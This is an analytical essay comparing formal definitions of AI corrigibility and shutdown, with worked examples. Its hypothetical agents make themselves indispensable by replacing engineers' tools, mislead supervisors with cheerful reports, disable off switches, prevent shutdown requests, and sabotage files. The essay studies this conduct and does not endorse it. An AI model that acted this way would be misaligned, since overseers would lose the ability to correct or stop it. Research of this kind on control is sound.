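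*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* criticises Carey and Everitt's framework for assuming an explicit human utility. It gives the agent five separate goals in strict order of priority: deferring to the human, preserving access to the off switch, truthfulness, low impact, and the ordinary task. The agent is rewarded directly for truthfulness, getting +1 if every message it sends is true and −1 otherwise.

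An agent that sends no messages also gets +1, because none of its messages is false. The silent update agent would therefore get the full reward for truthfulness, as would an agent that told the supervisor only true but irrelevant things. This reward usefully rules out lies, but it doesn't ensure that the human is informed.

A machine could also make some of the requests. In the earlier example of a coding agent, replacing the human testers with Anthropic's classifier would cut the possible loss from 0.86 to 0.11 per command, which is still far from certainty. The classifier also relies on a general idea of what is dangerous, which may not match a particular user's values.

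### Approximating caution

To make an agent cautious, Carey and Everitt suggest two kinds of penalty that encourage small or reversible effects. Attainable utility preservation penalises actions that change how well the agent could achieve a range of other goals. Future-task methods encourage the agent to keep possible later tasks achievable. Both require someone to choose which goals or tasks to include.

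The version in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* works with the agent's beliefs, so it applies even if the agent can't observe everything. For k auxiliary goals with values u_1 to u_k, the penalty is

(1/k) Σ |E_b[u_i] − E_b′[u_i]|,

where b is the agent's current belief about the state of the world and b′ is its predicted belief after the action.

In the server example, the agent replaced the engineers' tools with ones that only it could use. Suppose there are four auxiliary goals, one of which is that the engineers can run the servers themselves. If replacing the tools lowers the value of that goal from 1 to 0 and leaves the others unchanged, the penalty is 1/4. Because this design puts low impact ahead of the task, the agent would not replace the tools. But if the designers had left this goal out, the penalty would be zero and the agent could make itself indispensable.

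If the auxiliary goals describe what the agent can do, the server agent has lost nothing, because it can still do everything with its own tools. But caution concerns the human's position after a shutdown, so a penalty based on auxiliary goals or future tasks should measure what people could still do with the agent switched off.

The formula also penalises improvements as well as reductions. Suppose one of the auxiliary goals is a working off switch, and the switch works 98% of the time. Repairing it would raise that goal's value by 0.02 and incur a penalty, although Soares and colleagues wanted a corrigible system to make such repairs. Counting only reductions would avoid this, at least for goals where more is clearly better.

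These penalties may make caution more likely, but a small penalty does not show that E[U_{S=0}] is at least zero, because an action can leave every auxiliary goal unchanged and still harm people in a way nobody listed. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* uses Proposition 6 to prove that its agent benefits the human, but the proof assumes that the human is vigilant and that shutdown does no harm on average. The agent no longer needs to know U, but its deployers must know enough about U to tell whether those assumptions hold.

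## Definitions by incentive, intention and utility structure

Whether an agent is shutdown instructable depends on what it does and what happens as a result. Other definitions depend on what the agent is trying to do, what it could gain, or what utility function it maximises, and they can classify the same agent differently.

### Influence on purpose and by accident

Suppose an agent installs an update every night and can send its supervisor either a plain report or a cheerful one. One update in ten is faulty, and a warning light comes on when this happens. The supervisor ignores the light after a cheerful report, but after a plain one she heeds it and asks the agent to stop, which it does.

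Two agents send the cheerful report. The first gets a reward of 1 for each update it installs, so it expects a reward of 1 a night if it sends the cheerful report and 0.9 if it sends the plain one. The second gets its reward from readers' ratings of the report, which average 1 for cheerful reports and 0.9 for plain ones. In both cases the supervisor misses every faulty update, so neither agent ensures vigilance.

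Accounts that rely on intention separate the two. As Carey describes it, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) and Ward and colleagues (2024) ask whether an agent would have chosen differently if it had known that a certain effect would happen anyway. Let π be the policy the agent chose and π′ an alternative with a lower expected reward. In the simplest case, the agent intends to influence the request H if

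E_{π′}[R_{H(π)}] ≥ E_π[R].

R is the agent's reward, and the subscript H(π) means that the supervisor makes the requests she would have made under π. If she also ignored the light after a plain report, the first agent would get 1 for sending one, the same as it now gets for the cheerful report, so it sends the cheerful report in order to influence her. The second agent would still get only 0.9 for a plain report, so its influence on her is accidental. In the full definition, H may also be one of several variables that together make up the difference, as long as all of them are needed.

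Carey distinguishes intention from an instrumental control incentive. An agent has such an incentive over the supervisor's response H when, under every optimal policy, its expected reward would change if she responded as she would have to some other decision. Unlike intention, which depends on what the agent believes, this incentive depends on how the world actually works. A third notion, the impact incentive, also covers side effects. It exists when optimal behaviour moves a variable away from where some baseline policy would have left it.

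The table applies these tests to the two agents and two others, with plain reports as the baseline.

| Agent | Supervisor vigilant? | Intends to influence her? | Incentive to influence her? | Impact on her requests? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sends cheerful reports to install more updates | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sends cheerful reports to get better ratings | No | No | No | Yes |
| Sends cheerful reports to distract a supervisor who always heeds the light | Yes | Yes | No | No |
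| Sends plain reports so that she can stop faulty updates | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The last agent shares the company's goals and sends plain reports because they lead to better decisions. By the formal test, it intends to influence its supervisor as much as the first agent does. So intending to influence someone is not enough for manipulation, and a definition would also have to distinguish informing people from misleading them.

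The impact column matches vigilance here only because the baseline keeps the supervisor vigilant. Carey also points out that penalising an agent's impact on a variable gives it a reason to control that variable. For example, an agent that lost reward whenever its supervisor departed from her usual pattern of requests would try to stop her from changing it.

### Whether behaviour is the better test

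Carey and Everitt's definition is easier to test, and it does not assume that the agent was designed in a particular way, for instance to maximise utility.

An example in Carey's thesis, which he credits to the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, shows that whether a system has an incentive can depend on how someone chooses to model it. A Q-learner is a program that estimates how much reward each action will eventually bring and takes the action with the highest estimate. If the whole program is modelled as an agent that seeks reward, it has an incentive to influence its future situation. If only the part that picks the highest estimate is modelled as the agent, any influence on the future is a side effect. The physical system is the same in both cases, and the choice of model doesn't change whether it stops on request.

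Ease of testing is a weaker argument, because behaviour can also provide evidence of intention. Carey reports that Ward and colleagues devised a behavioural version of the incentive test and applied it to language models. In the example above, a tester could tell both agents that nobody will be able to stop them tonight. The first agent would then have no reason to prefer the cheerful report, but the second would still have one. This test works only if the agents believe the tester.

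Knowing an agent's intention also helps predict how it will behave with other people. If stopping it is harmless, the agent whose cheerful reports fail to distract its supervisor is shutdown instructable with her, but it probably would not be with someone more easily distracted. Intention affects which remedy will work, too. An indifference method would remove the first agent's motive for cheerful reports but not the second agent's, because ratings have nothing to do with shutdown. A developer who knew only that the supervisor kept missing faulty updates could not tell which remedy to try.

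### Five utility terms in order of priority

In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Aran Nayebi specifies what a corrigible agent should maximise. His basic model is a version of Garber and colleagues' off-switch game in which the assistant also sends a message, and it disables its off switch if it acts immediately. The assistant maximises the weighted sum α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + α₃U₃ + α₄U₄ + α₅U₅.

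| Term | Value |
|---|---|
| U₁, deference | +1 for waiting, −1 for acting at once or shutting itself down |
| U₂, access to the switch | Minus the expected change in whether the switch works |
| U₃, truthfulness | +1 if every message is true, −1 otherwise |
| U₄, low impact | Minus the average change in a set of auxiliary goals |
| U₅, the task | The human's utility from the action or from stopping, between −B and B |

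Each weight is larger than the next, and three further conditions keep the lower terms from outweighing the higher ones:

α₁ > α₃ + α₄/2 + Bα₅
α₃ > α₄/2 + Bα₅
α₄ > 2Bα₅/c

For the proof to work, c has to be the size of the smallest impact penalty above zero.

Suppose B is 1 and c is 0.25. Weights of 16, 11, 10, 9 and 1 then meet all the conditions. If the assistant waits, its lowest possible total is 16 − 10 − 9 − 1 = −4, which it gets by lying, having the greatest possible impact and doing as badly as possible at the task. If it acts at once, its highest possible total is −16 + 10 + 1 = −5. So it waits, whatever it expects from the task.

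An agent that works on its own is obedient if it stops when asked. This is a much weaker requirement than the one on Nayebi's assistant, which has to ask before every action. The assistant therefore relies more on people's attention, which was poor in Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands.

Nayebi argues that no single reward could achieve this in every environment. For example, an agent that could rewire its reward to give more than twice any ordinary amount would do so. But his own assistant's weighted sum of five terms is also a single number, so the argument seems to apply to that assistant too, if it could rewire the total.

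### The three conditions restated

Nayebi translates Carey and Everitt's conditions into his model, keeping vigilance close to the original. Vigilance requires the human to refuse whenever the action would be worse on average than stopping, given what she observes, the assistant's message and the fact that the assistant is waiting.

Obedience becomes the requirement that a refusal always leads to a state in which the assistant is off. As printed, this is true by definition, because the set of "off" states includes every state that follows a refusal. If the switch were broken and the assistant kept running, that would still count as shutdown. The second utility term uses the same set, so it is always zero. One could fix both problems by defining "off" independently of refusals, as Carey and Everitt do when they require the system and its subagents to have stopped.

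Caution changes the most. The original condition takes account of anything the agent did before the shutdown. Nayebi's condition is

E[u_o(S₀)] ≥ 0,

where u_o is the human's utility from stopping and S₀ is the starting state, before the assistant has done anything. In his one-round game this makes no difference, because nothing the assistant does beforehand can change the value of stopping. But he keeps the same condition for games with many rounds, where it can. The indispensable server agent would pass. Stopping it at the start costs the company nothing, even though stopping it later costs 10. So this version of caution no longer depends on the agent's earlier acts.

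Other parts of the design may catch such an agent. The low-impact term would, if the designers had listed the right auxiliary goal. Nayebi also adds a "control meter", L, which rises from 0 to 1 as people lose control, and suggests multiplying the value of stopping by 1 − L to penalise late shutdowns. This works when stopping has a positive value, but for the server agent it would turn a loss of 10 into a loss of 5 once people had lost half their control, making a late shutdown look better than an early one.

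The guarantee that people benefit is also weaker over many rounds. Let g be the lowest expected task utility in any round without a safety failure. The printed result is informative only if g is at least B, the highest possible task utility. Expected task utility would therefore have to equal B in every such round, and even then the guarantee holds only if the assistant makes no errors. The one-round guarantee holds despite small errors whenever g is above zero.

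### Corrigible but harmful, beneficial but incorrigible

Nayebi also proves that corrigibility and benefit are logically independent, meaning that neither implies the other. He gives one example in each direction.

In the first case, the action is always worth −2 to the human and stopping is worth −1. The assistant waits, tells the truth and acts only with approval, so it meets all the one-round criteria for corrigibility. But the human approves everything and gets −2.

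In the second case, the action is always worth some small positive amount and stopping is worth 0. The assistant says nothing, disables its off switch and acts. The human benefits, although the assistant has violated the criteria on deference and access to the switch. Nayebi counts its silence as a third violation, but a silent assistant gets the maximum score on his truthfulness term.

The first example is consistent with Carey and Everitt's proof that shutdown instructability guarantees a benefit, because it does not meet two of their conditions. The human is not vigilant, since she approves an action that is worse than stopping, and stopping is itself harmful. Either failure alone would have been enough to cause a loss. If stopping were worth 0, she would still lose 2 by approving everything, and if she refused everything, she would still lose 1.

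The independence result therefore applies to definitions that concern only the agent. Carey and Everitt get a guarantee because their definition also covers the human and the consequences of stopping, so a developer can't establish that guarantee just by designing the agent well. The assistant in the second example is disobedient by their definition, but it is shutdown aligned because acting is always better for the human than stopping.

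### Leaving the shutdown button alone

Thornley (2024) poses the shutdown problem as the task of designing agents that:

1. shut down when someone presses a shutdown button;
2. do not try to prevent or cause the pressing of the button;
3. otherwise pursue goals competently.

The second condition concerns what the agent tries to do, so the agent that sends cheerful reports to improve its ratings would meet it. In another way, the condition is stricter than vigilance. If an agent lied to its supervisor to stop her from requesting a needless shutdown, she could still be vigilant, but the agent would fail the condition because it tried to prevent the request. The third condition excludes an agent that shuts down as soon as someone switches it on. Shutdown instructability allows such an agent as long as stopping is harmless.

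Thorstad replaces the button with any kind of shutdown request, drops the ban on causing requests, and applies the conditions only in specified circumstances. Because he is assessing arguments about existential risk, he focuses on circumstances in which the agent's actions would lead to an existential catastrophe.

An agent that ignored every ordinary request to stop could meet these conditions. They suit Thorstad's question but are too weak as a general definition of control. Someone also has to judge whether the circumstances apply, and if that is the agent, it may ignore a request because it has failed to see the danger. The AI with a sign error in Carey's earlier example would do this, since it believes the risky action helps everyone.

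Thornley's theorem concerns an agent that can leave the shutdown button alone, make a press less likely or make it more likely. Under six assumptions, an agent that prefers the outcome without a press will reliably try to prevent one, and an agent with the opposite preference will try to cause one. The most disputed assumption is that the agent cares only about the effects of tampering with the button, not about the tampering itself.

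Thorstad objects that this describes an agent before anyone has asked it to stop. He gives the example of his dog, which wants to eat something unpleasant but drops it when told to. Similarly, an AI system may prefer to carry on until someone asks it to stop, and then prefer to stop, either because the request is evidence of danger or because the system cares about people's wishes.

This is a good reply to the claim that agents will refuse requests. It is a less convincing reply to the claim that agents will prevent them, because an agent that prevents a request never receives the evidence that would have changed its decision. Similarly, a dog that always drops things when told may still learn to eat them out of earshot. An agent that shared its supervisor's goals would have an incentive to let her make requests, as in the off-switch game, but whether agents will share our goals is also disputed.

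### Agents that cause their own shutdown

Shutdown instructability has no separate rule against an agent causing its own shutdown, but caution excludes some harmful ways of doing so. Suppose an agent corrupts files worth 2 to the company so that someone will switch it off. Stopping the agent does not restore the files, so its expected utility under a forced shutdown is −2 and it is not cautious. But if the agent had already done work worth 3, the total would be +1 and it would be cautious despite the same sabotage. Thornley's second condition forbids the sabotage in both cases, and Thorstad's version permits it in both.

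Thornley and colleagues have also proposed a preference structure that aims to remove an agent's motive to cause or prevent shutdown. The agent has preferences only between runs of the same length, so it never prefers a longer run to a shorter one. Thorstad describes experiments by Cullen and colleagues (2026), who trained agents to collect coins in small grids and to choose at random between short and long runs. In his example, a run lasts two steps unless the agent presses a button that adds three more. An ordinary agent learns to press the button and collects more coins, while an agent trained to choose at random presses it only some of the time, however many coins it could gain.

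Thorstad objects to the lost performance, which he calls a safety tax. Carey and Everitt's definition suggests another worry, that an agent with no preference about when it stops may not stop when asked. If the end of the short run represented a requested shutdown, an agent that delayed it half of the time would be obedient only half of the time.

### Limitations of causal models

Carey ends his thesis with three limitations of analysing AI safety through causal models of incentives. The first is practical. To keep a recommender system from manipulating its users' preferences, a developer has to know either how the system models the manipulation or how those preferences would have developed without it. Most leading systems do not use causal models, and data on users can be expensive.

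A theorem by Richens and Everitt (2024) offers some hope, since it implies that an agent must learn the causal structure of its environment to succeed across a wide enough range of changes. Carey replies that real systems are not that general. Anything they have learned may also be spread over millions of weights, where overseers can't easily read or change it.

The second limitation is that causal diagrams do not show how strong an influence is. Carey therefore recommends starting from a safety problem, such as control, and using incentive concepts where they help, rather than developing the concepts first and then looking for applications.

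Third, some of the definitions compare outcomes that can't both happen. To test whether an agent intends to influence its supervisor, for example, experimenters need to know what she would have done on the same night after a different report. They can compare averages over many nights, but they can observe only one response on any given night and need further assumptions to infer the other.

The three conditions of shutdown instructability largely avoid this problem, because a tester can impose requests or shutdowns in many similar cases and average the results, although someone still has to know how good those results are for the human. The non-obstruction theorem still has the problem, because its definition of a vigilance-preserving change compares the same person before and after a change of mind, with every random factor held fixed.

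### One request, one person and a known model

Carey and Everitt's snapshots of a long interaction, each covering a single request, can miss slow changes. Suppose an agent has done work worth 10, and each night it makes the company slightly more dependent on it, which lowers the value of a shutdown by 0.1. The agent is cautious in every snapshot for 100 nights and fails only on the 101st. Nayebi's definition for many rounds would rule out this behaviour on the first night, because it forbids any action that raises the control meter above the level it would have if the agent did nothing. But this works only if the designers have recognised that the action carries a risk.

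Small failure rates also add up over time. An agent that independently ignores each request with 1% probability has a 63% chance of ignoring at least one of a hundred requests. Nayebi proves that no procedure can decide, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility. An efficient check is possible over a limited number of steps, so a long-running agent would need repeated checks.

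A binary request, which can only tell the agent to stop or carry on, is also crude. If an agent does one job worth 3 and another worth −1, a vigilant human can let it continue, because the total of 2 is better than the 0 she would get by shutting it down. She would do better if she could stop only the second job. A person whose only option is a full stop may therefore put up with many smaller harms. A binary request also can't convey missing context or a correction, which were the most common reasons users interrupted Claude Code.

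The restriction to one human is easier to relax. Suppose several people can each stop an agent, and each is vigilant about their own utility. The benefit proof's argument then applies to each person separately, so everyone does at least as well on average as under a forced shutdown. But the agent may be stopped very often. If each of a million users independently has a one-in-a-million chance of making a needless request on a given day, somebody will stop it on about 63% of days. Requiring a majority would avoid this, but the guarantee would no longer cover people in the minority.

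The three conditions depend on a known causal model to different degrees. A company can test obedience by sending requests, without modelling anything beyond the shutdown itself. To assess vigilance, it has to decide what counts as the supervisor's information, and a mistake can reverse the result. Suppose there is no warning light, but a colleague phones the supervisor whenever an update is faulty, and she acts on half of the calls. If the model includes the calls, she counts as lapsing on one night in twenty. If the modeller doesn't know about the calls, the assessment depends only on the average over all nights, which is positive, so she counts as vigilant.
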